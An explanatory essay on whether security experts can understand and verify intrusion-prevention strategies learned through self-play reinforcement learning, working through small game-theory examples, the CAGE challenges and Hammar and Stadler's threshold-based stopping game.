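# Can security experts understand and verify defence strategies learned through self-play?

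## Intrusion prevention as a game, and what it means to check a strategy

Intrusion prevention means keeping attackers out of an organisation's network and stopping those who get in before they reach anything valuable. Security staff have traditionally written its rules by hand. Since 2020 some researchers have instead had programs learn the rules through self-play, in which one program plays the attacker, another plays the defender, and both improve over many thousands of simulated games. Hammar and Stadler (2020) opened this line of work with a very abstract model in *Finding Effective Security Strategies through Reinforcement Learning and Self-Play*. They inspected the learned strategies themselves and reported that the strategies resembled human ones, but they did not test whether outside experts could check them.

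Such training produces a strategy, also called a policy, which is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in each situation a player can observe. An organisation that lets a learned strategy control its firewall will want to know what the strategy will do. This is hard to find out, partly because the rule is stored in the numerical weights of a neural network, and partly because a good defence against an adaptive opponent can look like a series of mistakes.

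### What a defender sees, and what it can do

An intrusion detection system is software that monitors a network or a single machine for signs of an incident. An intrusion prevention system can also try to stop what it finds. According to *Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems* (2007), a bulletin from the US standards institute NIST, organisations usually place network-based systems at a boundary, near a firewall, to analyse passing traffic, while host-based systems monitor the logs, running processes and file changes of one important machine.

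Suricata, a widely used detection program, reports suspicious traffic as alerts. The sample alert in Suricata's *Eve JSON Format* records that a machine at an internal address sent a web request to an outside server. It lists the detection rule that matched (a suspicious request to a bare numeric address, with a fake browser label), the category "Potentially Bad Traffic", a severity of 2, and the action "allowed", which means that the traffic went through. Malware produces requests like that, but so do harmless, badly written programs, and the alert doesn't show which kind of program sent this one. NIST gives the simpler example of a user who mistypes an address and so tries to connect to a system without authorisation. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), the institute's current guidance, adds that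 there are generally too many suspicious events for people to review unless software filters them first. The defender therefore works from noisy evidence and almost never sees the attacker directly.

The defender has only a few kinds of response. Staff can patch a vulnerable program, block an address or close a port at the firewall, isolate a machine from the rest of the network, or restore it by wiping it and rebuilding it from a clean copy. All of these have drawbacks. A patch usually needs testing and a restart, and closing a port may block legitimate traffic. Isolating a server cuts off its users. Restoring a machine takes it out of use for a while and destroys any evidence not copied beforehand.

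Simulations express these losses as points. The CAGE Challenges are public contests in which learned agents defend a simulated network, and *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (Kiely, Bowman and colleagues, 2023) describes the scoring of the second one. The defender loses 1 point whenever it restores a machine. At every step it also loses 0.1 for each ordinary host that the attacker fully controls (beyond the attacker's starting point) and 1 for each server. It loses 10 when the attacker disrupts the operational server. Restoring a workstation is therefore worth the lost point only if the attacker would otherwise have held it for at least ten steps or could have used it to reach a server, which is often the case in this contest.

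### Playbooks

Many organisations settle such choices in advance with a response playbook, a document that lists the steps people should take in a given scenario. The incident playbook in CISA's *Cybersecurity Incident & Vulnerability Response Playbooks* (2021), which the US cybersecurity agency wrote for federal civilian agencies, applies to confirmed malicious activity where staff have declared a major incident or cannot yet rule one out. It covers an attacker moving from machine to machine, but normally not common malware on one computer. To contain an attack, staff can isolate the affected systems, update the firewall, close particular ports or change administrators' passwords. Before choosing, they should weigh how each measure affects services and evidence, and how long it will last. If they find new signs of compromise, they return to analysis. They re-image machines and install patches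 only after containment, and then watch for the attacker's return, since intruders often leave more than one back door.

Software can run some playbooks directly. *CACAO Security Playbooks Version 2.0*, a 2023 standard from the industry body OASIS, defines a format for writing playbooks as workflows. Some steps are commands for a machine and others are instructions for a person. One sample instruction is to disconnect a machine from the network and phone whoever is on call. OASIS expects most shared playbooks to need changes before they work in another organisation.

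A playbook is useful because an analyst can read it, disagree with a line and change that line, but its coverage is limited. Nelson and colleagues say it is impossible to write detailed procedures for every possible situation, and their 2025 guide leaves out how-to detail because it changes too often and varies too much between organisations. Opponents can also study a fixed procedure. CISA warns that some adversaries monitor the defensive response and change their methods to evade it, so a hasty first move can tip them off. Game theory deals with problems like this, in which each side's best move depends on what the other side expects.

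### Learning a strategy by self-play

Researchers usually write the contest down as a Markov game. At any moment the network is in some state: the attacker holds these machines, the defender has patched those holes. Both players act, each receives a reward, and the network moves to a new state that depends only on the present state and the moves just made, whatever the earlier history. In a zero-sum game, the attacker gains exactly what the defender loses. Neither player sees the whole state, which is what partial observation means. The attacker does not know the layout until it scans, and the defender sees alerts, from which it can at best form a belief, a probability that an intrusion is under way. (One school of later work looks for strategies that act as soon as this belief passes a fixed threshold.)

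Reinforcement learning is trial and error with a score. The program tries actions, collects rewards, and adjusts itself so that actions which did better than average become more likely. The quantity it tries to make as large as possible is the expected total reward of its strategy π:

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t}\,r_{t+1}\right]$$

Here r is the reward that follows the action at step t, T is the last step, and E is the average over everything random: the alerts, the opponent's moves, and any random choices the strategy makes. The discount factor γ makes later rewards count slightly less than early ones. Hammar and Stadler set it to 0.999, so a reward a hundred steps away keeps about 90 per cent of its weight. Because J is an average, strategies with very different worst losses can get the same score. Without discounting, for example, a defender that loses 1 point every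 night scores the same as one that loses 365 points on one night of the year.

A realistic computer network has far too many possible situations to list in a table with an action beside each. The strategy is therefore a policy network, a neural network that receives an observation and returns a probability for every available action. Training changes the neural network's weights, which a security analyst can't review line by line as they could a playbook.

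In self-play, attacker and defender both learn by playing against current or past versions of each other. Both start with random strategies, play a batch of games, update from the results and play again, ideally until the strategies stop changing. Past versions matter because a player that trains only against its latest opponent can adapt to it so closely that it becomes ineffective against others. Hammar and Stadler note that the strategies often stabilise in practice, but that nobody has formally proved they will. It is simpler to train the defender against a scripted attacker, which follows fixed, hand-written rules. The second CAGE Challenge used three scripted attackers. One of them does nothing, to test whether the defender can recognise that it is not under attack.

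### Two servers

A small game can show what changes when the opponent can learn. An organisation has a database server worth 3 and a print server worth 1. Each night the attacker picks one server to attack and the defender picks one to protect, neither knowing the other's choice. If the attacker picks the unprotected server, the defender loses that server's value. Otherwise, the defender loses nothing.

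If the defender protects the database server every night, as seems sensible, an attacker who notices will attack the print server every night, and the defender will lose 1 each time. Suppose instead that the defender protects the database server with probability *p* and the print server otherwise. An attack on the database server succeeds only when the defender is protecting the print server, so the expected loss is 3(1 − *p*). The expected loss from an attack on the print server is *p*. The attacker will choose the server with the larger expected loss. Raising *p* lowers the expected loss at the database server and raises it at the print server, so the defender does best where the two are equal. Solving 3(1 − *p*) = *p* gives *p* = 3/4 and an expected loss of 3/4 whatever the attacker does.

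| Defender's strategy | Expected loss if the attacker picks the database server | Expected loss if the attacker picks the print server | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always protect the database server | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Always protect the print server | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Toss a fair coin | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Protect the database server with probability 3/4 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

A mixed strategy chooses among actions at random, with set probabilities. How well it performs depends on those probabilities. Randomness alone is not enough, since the coin toss does worse than the predictable rule.

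The attacker can make the same calculation. If it attacks the database server with probability *q*, a defender who protects the database server loses 1 − *q* on average, and a defender who protects the print server loses 3*q*. These are equal at *q* = 1/4, so the attacker should attack the print server three nights out of four. The print server is worth less, but the defender also protects it less often. A best response is a strategy that does best against a given opponent strategy (several may tie). A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies that are best responses to each other, and the two mixtures derived here are such a pair. Neither player can improve on 3/4 by changing its own strategy alone.

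Exploitability measures how far a pair of strategies is from equilibrium. It is the sum of what each player could gain by switching to a best response while the other's strategy stays fixed, and it is zero at an equilibrium. If the defender protects the database server every night and the attacker uses the equilibrium mixture, the average loss is still 3/4, and the defender cannot reduce it by switching. But the attacker could raise the loss to 1 by attacking the print server every night, so the exploitability of the pair is 1/4.

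The average loss did not reveal this, and testing against a scripted opponent would be even more misleading. Against an attacker that always targets the database server, the defender that always protects it loses nothing, while the equilibrium defender loses 3/4 a night, so the test would rank the exploitable strategy higher.

The equilibrium defender protects the print server one night in four, because if it did so less often the attacker could gain by concentrating on that server. An expert reviewing the log could easily mistake one of those nights for an error. On Tuesday, for example, the defender protected the print server, the attacker took the more valuable database server, and the organisation lost 3. The expert could just as easily mistake a flawed strategy for a sound one. Ten nights in a row with the database server protected look sound, but they may come from an exploitable rule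 that always protects it. They may also come from the optimal strategy, which produces such a run about one time in eighteen. To check a mixed strategy, the expert has to look at its probabilities, which a single logged action does not show.

### Four things an expert may want

Someone who asks to understand a learned defender may want to predict what it will do, to know why it acted as it did, to have proof that it never does some particular thing, or to know that it performs well. They can have any one of these without the other three.

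Suppose an analyst has watched a defender for six months and noticed that it isolates a certain file server for ten minutes whenever the nightly backup starts. She can confidently predict this behaviour, but she can't tell whether the defender is reacting to the traffic volume, the hour, or some accident of its training. She also doesn't know whether it might one day do the same to the payroll system, or whether these isolations have ever stopped an intruder.

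Knowing the reason for one action is different from knowing how the defender behaves in general. Suppose an investigator replays an incident in which the defender cut off a laptop, and finds that it would have left the laptop alone without the forty failed logins in the preceding minute. The failed logins caused the action, but this explanation doesn't establish whether twenty would have had the same effect, or how the defender would have responded to forty from a server. It also doesn't show how often the defender cuts off the wrong laptop.

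An expert can prove something about a strategy without being able to predict its actions or knowing the reasons for them. For example, a hospital could put a filter between the defender and the firewall that rejects any command to isolate the patient-records server. Anyone who can read the filter can then prove that the defender never isolates that server, without examining the neural network. Researchers call more elaborate filters of this kind shields. The same proof would hold for a defender that does nothing or picks its remaining actions at random.

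A contest measures only how well a defender performs. Kiely and colleagues ran the defenders in the second CAGE Challenge for 1,000 games against each scripted attacker at each of three game lengths. In the thirty-step games against the attacker that heads straight for the operational server, the 95 per cent confidence intervals for three leading entries all fall between −3.64 and −3.36, which is close to a tie. Yet one entry mostly analysed machines and removed the intruder, while the other two relied on decoys, fake services that waste the attacker's time. This comparison is coarse because it uses only how often each entry took each type of action. Two entries had very similar profiles, but Kiely and colleagues declined to conclude that their strategies were similar, because the counts leave out the situations in which each one acted. The scores are precise, but an expert cannot use them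 to predict what any of these defenders would do next.

A strategy is interpretable when a competent person can predict its action in a new case and say what the action depends on. For a mixed strategy, that means predicting the probabilities. A strategy is verifiable when people can establish or refute a stated property of its behaviour using a repeatable procedure. The hospital's defender is verifiable in one respect but may be quite uninterpretable. Performance can also be verifiable if someone states it exactly. In the two-server game, two lines of arithmetic confirm that the expected loss is at most 3/4 against any attacker. That result applies to the game as written, with values of 3 and 1. If the print server is really worth 2, the best probability is 3/5 and the achievable expected loss is 6/5, while a defender that keeps the probability at 3/4 can have an expected loss as high as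 3/2.

Which of these an expert needs depends largely on the job. Nelson and colleagues recommend that incident handlers be able to choose containment actions by hand, instead of or alongside automatic ones. A handler who chooses by hand has to recognise a bad action within minutes, and an average score is of little use for that. An auditor who must sign off a rule about patient records has more use for the filter.

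The demands can also conflict. An expert may insist that the defender never leave the database server unprotected. This property is easy to state and prove, but the equilibrium strategy does not have it. In the two-server game, the only strategy that does is to always protect the database server, and its worst-case loss is a third higher than necessary. An organisation that could not survive losing its database might still prefer that strategy, because it would not accept the game's assumption that losing the database server once is exactly as bad as losing the print server three times.

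## What the first self-play defenders learned, and how far people could read it

Hammar and Stadler set their 2020 game on a network of four nodes: the attacker's computer, the target, and two machines in between. The attacker wins by compromising the target, and the defender wins by detecting the attacker first. The winner scores 1 and the loser −1.

Each node has nine attributes, all whole numbers from 0 to 9. Four measure how far the attacker has got with each of four types of attack, such as denial of service, which floods a machine with traffic. Another four measure the node's defences against the same types, and the ninth measures its ability to detect an attack. In every round each player makes one move. The attacker can scan a node, which reveals its defences, or attack it, which raises one attack attribute by 1. The attack succeeds once that attribute exceeds the matching defence,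 and the attacker can then see the node's neighbours. If the attack fails, the defender detects it with probability *d*/10, where *d* is the node's detection attribute. The defender raises any one defence or detection attribute by 1. It knows the whole layout and every weakness, but it cannot see the attack attributes.

In a conference talk that November, Hammar and Stadler showed starting values for one such network:

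| Node | Defence against attack types 1, 2, 3, 4 | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| First machine in between | 1, 9, 9, 8 | 1 |
| Second machine in between | 9, 9, 9, 8 | 1 |
| Target | 9, 1, 5, 8 | 1 |

If the defender does nothing, two attacks of type 1 compromise the first machine and two of type 2 compromise the target. One attack in each pair fails and carries a 10 per cent risk of detection, so the attacker wins 81 per cent of the time (0.9 × 0.9). The route through the second machine takes nine attacks of type 4 before the attacker reaches the target, and it succeeds only 39 per cent of the time. A defence of 9 is unbeatable because no attack attribute can exceed 9.

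If the defender spends every round raising the target's weak defence against type 2, an attacker who keeps using type 2 never catches up, because both numbers rise by 1 a round. An attacker who knows the defender's rule will use type 3 instead and win 53 per cent of the time. As in the two-server game, a fixed defence that works against a fixed attacker does badly against one who can study it.

### Training

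The game has four nodes with nine attributes each, and each of these 36 attributes can take ten values, so there are 10³⁶ possible states. The paper's formula gives 10⁸⁰ because it multiplies the four attack attributes by the five defence attributes, when by the definitions it should add them. The error makes no practical difference, because a computer that examined a billion states a second would still need about 3 × 10¹⁹ years to examine 10³⁶ states.

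Hammar and Stadler trained the players' neural networks with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement-learning method that limits how much a single update can change the strategy. Each player has 20 possible moves, five on each node, and they split the choice into two stages. One network picks a node *n*, and a second looks at that node and picks an action *a*. Given an observation *o*, the probability of the complete move is

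$$\pi(a,n\mid o)=\pi(n\mid o)\,\pi(a\mid n,o)$$

One network then chooses among four options and the other among five, instead of 20 at once. In the runs against fixed opponents, this version did better than both ordinary PPO and REINFORCE, an older and simpler method.

They tried three scenarios, all with weak detection. In scenario 1 the defences are strong, but every node has one weak point. Scenario 2 is similar, but only one of the two machines in between has a weak point. The network in the table appears to be the one from scenario 2. In scenario 3 the defences are weak everywhere. Each run lasted 10,000 iterations of 2,000 rounds, and they repeated it with five random seeds, which determine the starting weights and chance events. Every 50 iterations they added the current attacker and defender to a pool of past versions, and they drew opponents from this pool with probability 0.5.

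### What inspection showed

Before the self-play runs, Hammar and Stadler trained each player against a scripted opponent. The scripted defender always strengthened the weakest defence on the network, and the scripted attacker always continued the attack that had got furthest. After about 500 iterations, the learning attackers settled on deterministic strategies, which take the same action whenever the same situation arises. They scanned a neighbouring node and then exploited the weak point they found. The learning defenders' strategies were also mostly deterministic. They strengthened the target, patched weak points elsewhere, and learned to defend wherever the predictable attacker was likely to strike next. An expert could write these strategies down as a short set of rules, but they are suited to an opponent whose strategy never changes.

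In self-play, by contrast, the strategies that settled were "fully stochastic", meaning that in a given state they gave several actions a significant probability. Hammar and Stadler's explanation is that an adaptive attacker can learn to get round a deterministic defence, which fits the arithmetic above. But the strategies also start out random, and training may not have finished removing that randomness. Measuring exploitability would help to distinguish between these explanations. Hammar and Stadler instead measured the attacker's share of wins in 100 test games, which doesn't help to distinguish between them.

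In scenarios 1 and 2, that share steadied after about 1,000 iterations. In scenario 3, it swung back and forth more and more widely as training went on. Hammar and Stadler concluded that each player was overfitting to the other's latest strategy, and that the pool of past versions was not enough to prevent it.

Chasing of this kind is common when players have hidden information. In the two-server game, a defender who notices attacks on the print server moves its protection there, the attacker returns to the database server, and the cycle can continue indefinitely. According to *NashDreamer* (2026), the successful remedy has been to pull each player's strategy towards a reference strategy during training. A simple version is an entropy bonus, a small reward for keeping the probabilities spread out. In *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, Rudolph, Lichtlé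 and colleagues (2025) made over 7,000 training runs on five dice and board games for which they could compute exploitability exactly. PPO and similar methods did best on average with a bonus coefficient between 0.05 and 0.2. Hammar and Stadler had used 0.001, which was within the usual range of software defaults. A larger bonus might well have stabilised training in scenario 3, but Rudolph and colleagues did not test a security game.

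The scenario 3 defender has no settled strategy for an expert to review. An organisation could freeze and examine one version, but a version from a few hundred iterations later might defend quite differently, and the training run would give no basis for choosing between them. A steady win rate is only partly reassuring, because both players can keep changing their strategies while it stays the same.

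To their credit, Hammar and Stadler published the run that failed. McFadden, Foley and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 66 papers that apply deep reinforcement learning to security and found that only 19 demonstrated that training had settled. They excluded work with several learning agents, so their count is only weak evidence about self-play. They warn that strategies that have not settled behave unpredictably, especially in rare cases.

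### Similar to human strategies?

Hammar and Stadler write that the strategies "reflect common-sense knowledge and are similar to strategies of humans". They base this claim on their own inspection. They do not say how many states they looked at, how they chose them, or what they would have considered unlike a human strategy. They also do not report using outside judges or having people play the game, although their published software, *gym-idsgame*, has a manual play mode.

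The likeness they describe is very general. The defenders combined "threat identification with attack forecasting", and the attackers combined reconnaissance with targeted exploits. Almost any competent strategy for this game would fit those descriptions. The attacker can't see a node's defences until it scans the node, so any sensible player scans first. The defender can only strengthen defences or improve detection, so whatever it does will look like a person hardening a network. The resemblance may come from the rules of the game as much as from what the players learned.

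Hammar and Stadler illustrate only one strategy move by move, and it is an attacker's. The attacker scans a neighbour, exploits the weak point, then scans the target and exploits that. This strategy comes from the runs against the scripted defender, so their example of human-like play is neither a defence nor learned through self-play.

A better test would be to show security staff the same positions, record what they choose, and compare their choices with the learned probabilities. Even a close match would not settle whether an expert can check the strategy. The learned defender could match people's choices in common positions but do something strange in a rare one, and the people could be wrong too. Hammar and Stadler did not measure how well readers could predict the defender's next action or whether they could spot a flaw.

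In *Learning Intrusion Prevention Policies through Optimal Stopping* (2021), Hammar and Stadler list their own 2020 paper among studies that rely on "abstract assumptions", give no insight into the structure of the best strategies, and do not compare the learned strategies with the best ones.

### Actions that name no patch

When the defender raises the target's defence against attack type 3 from 5 to 6, the action is abstract in the sense that the model doesn't specify a program to patch, a port to close or a firewall rule to add. Hammar and Stadler suggest what some increases could represent. A higher defence against denial of service might be a limit on the rate of incoming traffic, and a higher detection attribute might be a new intrusion detection system. But an operator told to "raise attribute 3 on the target by 1" would still have to decide what to do, and two operators could reasonably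 do different things.

The defender's moves also have no side effects beyond using up the round. No user loses service and no machine restarts. There are no false alarms, because the defender can detect only a real attack, and detecting one wins the game. Such side effects are the main reason operators hesitate over defensive actions. A security expert could judge whether the 2020 strategies made sense as moves in the game, but would have little chance to apply their knowledge of networks.

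Hammar and Stadler left strategies for "specific network protocols and software" to future work. McFadden and colleagues give network defence on abstract graphs as an example of an assumption that would prevent real deployment, and they found assumptions that unrealistic in 10 of the 66 papers they examined. Later work added concrete actions gradually. In the first 2021 model, the defender's only action was to block all outside access at the gateway. Its successor, *Intrusion Prevention through Optimal Stopping* (2021), still left the choice of a specific measure for later. Hammar's doctoral thesis, *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* (2024), tests strategies on emulated infrastructure, where defensive actions are commands that run on real software. The thesis is based on six papers, which do not include the 2020 paper.

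### The case against approving such a strategy

A sceptic can build on all this to argue that no expert should approve a defender of this kind for a live network:

1. To approve a defender, an expert has to predict what it will do in cases that nobody has seen.
2. There are too many cases to list.
3. The strategy randomises, so even a case that the expert has examined has no single answer.
4. An operator cannot judge the actions until someone has translated them into real measures.

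The parts of this argument come from different researchers, who may not accept its conclusion. McFadden and colleagues, for instance, think reinforcement learning "holds genuine promise" for security.

Experts need to be able to predict what such defenders will do, because the defenders have no long record of good service to rely on instead. *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* (2026), an audit of a defence benchmark, reports that no defender known to be in production learned its responses by reinforcement learning. A record in simulation can mislead. McFadden and colleagues trained defenders on a fast copy of the network from the second CAGE Challenge, always letting the defender move before the attacker, a detail few reviewers would have thought to ask about. The defenders averaged −17.2 under that rule, where 0 is the best possible score, and −72.7 when the attacker moved first.

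People who want to prove that a defender's behaviour is safe, whether or not anyone understands it, don't think experts need to be able to predict its actions. They think an expert can approve a defender after proving that it will never take certain actions. A sceptic can fairly answer that the proof supports approval only if other evidence shows that the defence works.

The figure of 10³⁶ overstates the reviewer's task, because the defender cannot see the attack attributes and most states never arise in play. There are still too many cases to check, however. The defender sees 20 attributes and raises one each round, so ten rounds from a known start can lead to as many as 20 million different arrangements, or fewer if some defences are already near 9. A real network is harder to review because nobody can list all its possible states. *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence*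 (2026) describes the state of a real network as extremely large and almost never completely known.

Three of the rival views are objections to the argument at this point. The first is that researchers should choose a game whose solution is a simple rule. In Hammar and Stadler's 2021 model, for example, an optimal defender acts once its estimated probability of an intrusion passes a fixed threshold, so one number is enough to describe its strategy in every case. The second is that people can translate a trained network into readable rules, which would also cover every case if they matched the network's behaviour. The third, held by those who favour replays and explanations, is that a well-chosen sample of cases can teach an expert enough about the rest, even though nobody can list them all.

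Nyberg and Johnson (2023), in *Learning automated defense strategies using graph-based cyber attack simulations*, describe a practical danger of randomness in a learned policy. Their PPO defender could switch defences on but never off. An action with a 1 per cent probability at each step has a 63 per cent chance of happening at least once within 100 steps, so over a long game the defender could enable every defence with no attack under way. Nyberg and Johnson suggest ignoring actions below some minimum probability, or always taking the most likely one. That is reasonable against scripted attackers like theirs, but against an adaptive attacker it could remove the randomness that protects the defender, as always taking the most likely action would in the two-server game.

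The rival views can all accept that self-play strategies randomise. Randomness does not by itself rule out approval, because an expert can still check the probabilities, and a filter that forbids an action works regardless of which action the strategy selects.

**Translation.** This premise depends most on the 2020 model. When a CAGE defender restores a named machine, the action is already in terms an operator can judge. People who want agents to justify their actions in words reject the premise more generally, because the agent would supply the translation itself. The sceptic would ask whether the words matched the real cause of the action.

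All four premises hold for the 2020 defenders, and the argument against approving them is strong. How much an organisation gives up by refusing a learned defender depends on the alternative. Nyberg and Johnson, who note that neural networks' decisions can be difficult to interpret, compared theirs with a "tripwire" rule that anyone can read. When an alert reports that the attacker has taken a step, the rule switches on the defence that blocks that step. On a small, hand-built attack graph (a map of the steps open to an attacker), the neural network scored an average of −50 across different rates of false and missed alerts, and the tripwire averaged −73. On generated graphs of 40, 60 and 80 steps, the tripwire did better, so in this test an organisation with a system that large would have lost nothing by choosing the readable rule. Nyberg and Johnson used the same training settings at every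 size, however, so more tuning might have closed the gap.

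## The view that the game should be chosen so that its solution is a simple rule

The 2020 defenders were hard to review partly because nobody knew beforehand what a good strategy would look like. From 2021, Hammar and Stadler changed the game so that they could prove, before any training, that some optimal defence is a threshold rule, which acts once the defender's belief passes a fixed value. Training then only has to find that value. Hammar's 2024 thesis wants such a proof because the strategy is then short to write down and implement, and because the computer has far fewer candidates to search. Outside reviewers also benefit from the short form, although neither reason concerns them.

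In 2021 Hammar and Stadler proved the simplest case, with one defensive action and therefore one threshold. *Intrusion Prevention through Optimal Stopping* extended the proof to several actions, each with its own threshold. The attackers in that work followed scripts. *Learning Security Strategies through Game Play and Optimal Stopping* (Hammar and Stadler, 2022) let the attacker learn too, and *Learning Near-Optimal Intrusion Responses Against Dynamic Attackers* (Hammar and Stadler, 2023) gave a fuller account of the same game.

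### The stopping game

The game has three states: no intrusion, intrusion under way, and game over. At each step, both players either continue or "stop", which here means taking an action. The term comes from optimal stopping, the branch of mathematics about choosing the best moment to act.

The attacker can stop twice. Its first stop starts the intrusion, and its second abandons the intrusion and ends the game. In between, it runs attack commands drawn at random from a list, so the only thing it can adapt is its timing. The defender can stop L times, and each stop carries out the next action on a fixed list. In the experiments L was 7:

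| Actions left (l) | Next action | Cost if there is no intrusion | Reward during an intrusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | Revoke user certificates and recover accounts that may be compromised | 0.29 | 2.9 |
| 6 | Block addresses that the detection system has flagged | 0.33 | 3.3 |
| 5 | Drop traffic that triggers alerts of the lowest priority | 0.40 | 4.0 |
| 4 | Drop traffic that triggers alerts of the next priority up | 0.50 | 5.0 |
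| 3 | Drop traffic that triggers alerts of the next priority up | 0.67 | 6.7 |
| 2 | Drop traffic that triggers alerts of the highest priority | 1.00 | 10.0 |
| 1 | Block all incoming traffic, which ends the game | 2.00 | 20.0 |

The costs are 2/*l* and the rewards are 20/*l*, where *l* is the number of actions left. The defender also loses 1 for each step in which it does nothing while an intrusion continues. The chance that the intrusion fails at a given step is 1/(2*l*), so it rises from 1 in 14 with all seven actions left to 1 in 2 with one left.

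A step lasts 30 seconds, so in the model a needless block of all incoming traffic carries the same penalty as one minute of intrusion. The manager of an online shop could dispute that comparison without knowing any game theory, which is an advantage of a model with so few numbers.

At each step, the defender sees only a count of alerts, weighted by priority. The attacker sees the same alerts, the defender's past actions and the true state. Hammar and Stadler chose this imbalance so that the defence strategies would have to work against an attacker with inside information.

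### From alerts to a belief

Write *b* for the defender's belief that an intrusion is under way, and write *f*(*o* | 1) and *f*(*o* | 0) for the probabilities of an alert count *o* with and without one. Bayes' rule gives the new belief after the defender sees *o*:

$$b'=\frac{b\,f(o\mid 1)}{b\,f(o\mid 1)+(1-b)\,f(o\mid 0)}$$

Suppose the belief starts at 0.1, and a high count has probability 0.6 during an intrusion and 0.1 otherwise. One high count raises the belief to 0.06/(0.06 + 0.09) = 0.4. A second raises it to 0.24/(0.24 + 0.06) = 0.8. A defender with a threshold of 0.5 waits after the first high count and acts after the second.

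An analyst can work out other cases in advance. Each high count multiplies the odds of an intrusion by 6, and each low count multiplies them by 4/9. The sequence high, low, high brings the belief to 0.64 and triggers the action. The sequence high, low, low, high brings it only to 0.44, so the defender waits. The strategy is interpretable because its action depends only on how many high and low counts have occurred so far.

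The example leaves out the chance that the attacker has just started. In the game an intrusion can begin at any step, so the defender has to allow for that chance too. To calculate it, the defender needs to know or assume the attacker's strategy.

### The threshold theorem

Hammar and Stadler prove that, for any strategy the attacker might follow, there are thresholds

$$\alpha_1\ge\alpha_2\ge\dots\ge\alpha_L$$

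such that the defender has a best response of this form: with *l* actions left, take the next one exactly when *b* ≥ α*ₗ*.

The proof needs a condition on the alerts called total positivity of order 2, which means that a higher alert count is never weaker evidence of an intrusion than a lower one. Formally, the ratio *f*(*o* | 1)/*f*(*o* | 0) must not fall as *o* rises. The example above meets the condition because the ratio is 4/9 for a low count and 6 for a high one. A network could fail it if the nightly backup set off thousands of harmless alerts while a typical intruder set off a few hundred, because a count in the thousands would then be weaker evidence of an intrusion than a count in the hundreds.

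To test the condition, Hammar and Stadler compared pairs of alert counts under the alert distributions they had fitted to measurements. Almost all of about 72 million comparisons satisfied the condition, and they concluded that they could assume it. But the theorem requires every comparison to satisfy the condition, so strictly speaking the theorem doesn't apply to the fitted distributions. A few small exceptions probably change little, though the proof doesn't give any way to tell how much.

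A matching result holds for the attacker if the defender's probability of acting never falls as the belief rises, and is 1 when the belief is 1. One best response for the attacker is then to stay out whenever the defender is likely enough to act, and to abandon an intrusion once the defender becomes likely enough to act.

Hammar and Stadler also prove that the game has an equilibrium, generally in mixed strategies. The defender needs to randomise because the attacker has inside information. If the defender used one known threshold of 0.5, an attacker who could follow the defender's belief would know at every step whether the defender was about to take its next action, and could time its exit accordingly.

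### More actions left, lower threshold

The 2022 and 2023 papers contain a contradiction that matters to anyone checking the strategy. In the theorem, the highest threshold, α₁, applies when the defender has one action left, so at any given belief a defender with more actions left should be at least as ready to act. But both papers describe a plot of the learned strategies as showing that the defender's probability of stopping decreases with *l*, the number of actions left.

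Hammar's thesis makes clear that the theorem means that if acting is optimal with *l* − 1 actions left, it is also optimal with *l* or more. Its version of the study keeps the ordering of the thresholds but omits the contradictory sentence and the plot.

The scoring supports the same conclusion. For a defender that looks only one step ahead and faces an attacker that continues, acting has an expected score of 20*b*/*l* − 2(1 − *b*)/*l*, and waiting has an expected score of −*b*. Acting is better when *b* exceeds 2/(22 + *l*), which is 0.087 with one action left and 0.069 with seven. The true thresholds will differ, because a good defender looks further ahead, but it makes sense that the threshold is higher when fewer actions are left, because cutting off every customer takes more evidence to justify than resetting some accounts.

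The error is probably a slip in notation, since the sentence would be correct if *l* counted the actions already used, but it appears in two versions of the paper. That a reader can catch such a mistake is some evidence for the view. Readers can do so because the strategy comes with a stated ordering to check against, while the 2020 networks came with nothing comparable.

### Learning the thresholds

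The theorem gives the form of a best response but not the numbers. To find them, Hammar and Stadler designed Threshold Fictitious Self-Play, or T-FP. In fictitious play, an old method from game theory, each player repeatedly finds a best response to the other's average past behaviour. T-FP works as follows:

1. Both players start with random thresholds. The defender has seven, and the attacker has 14, because it needs one for starting and one for leaving at each value of *l*.
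2. The algorithm searches for the defender's best response to the attacker's current strategy. Beginning from fresh random thresholds, it nudges all seven at once, each up or down at random. It plays one game with the nudged thresholds and one with the opposite nudge, and moves the thresholds towards whichever scored better. It repeats this 50 times.
3. It does the same for the attacker against the defender's current strategy.
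4. It adds the new thresholds to a store for each player. A player's new strategy is then an average over everything in its store.
5. It estimates exploitability, and returns to step 2 unless the estimate is small enough.

The averaging should discourage the kind of chasing that spoiled scenario 3 in 2020, because adding one new best response to hundreds of others barely changes the strategy the opponent faces.

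A sharp threshold is awkward to train, because a tiny nudge usually changes nothing. T-FP therefore uses a smooth curve that is nearly a step. With threshold α, the probability of acting at belief *b* is

$$P(\text{act})=\left(1+\left(\frac{b(1-\alpha)}{\alpha(1-b)}\right)^{-20}\right)^{-1}$$

For a threshold of 0.5 this gives about 2 per cent at a belief of 0.45, 50 per cent at 0.5 and 98 per cent at 0.55.

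Step 2 does not always find a true best response. Hammar notes in the thesis that the search is guaranteed only to converge to a local optimum, meaning thresholds that no small change would improve. Exploitability estimates can likewise be too low if the program that looks for a better reply misses the best one.

### Results

Hammar and Stadler emulated 31 devices, including web servers, databases and a gateway, with simulated clients arriving at random. The alerts came from Snort, an intrusion detection and prevention program. They fitted the alert distributions to measurements from 23,000 steps, or about eight days of traffic. Then they trained the strategies in simulation for 500 iterations, in four separate runs of about five hours each. After every iteration, they tested the strategies in 500 simulated games and five emulated ones. The learning curves levelled off after about 100 iterations,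 with exploitability close to zero.

T-FP reached low exploitability much faster than neural fictitious self-play, a general method that follows a similar scheme but keeps the strategies in neural networks and doesn't use thresholds. This is expected if good strategies have the assumed form, because T-FP searches over seven numbers instead of thousands of weights.

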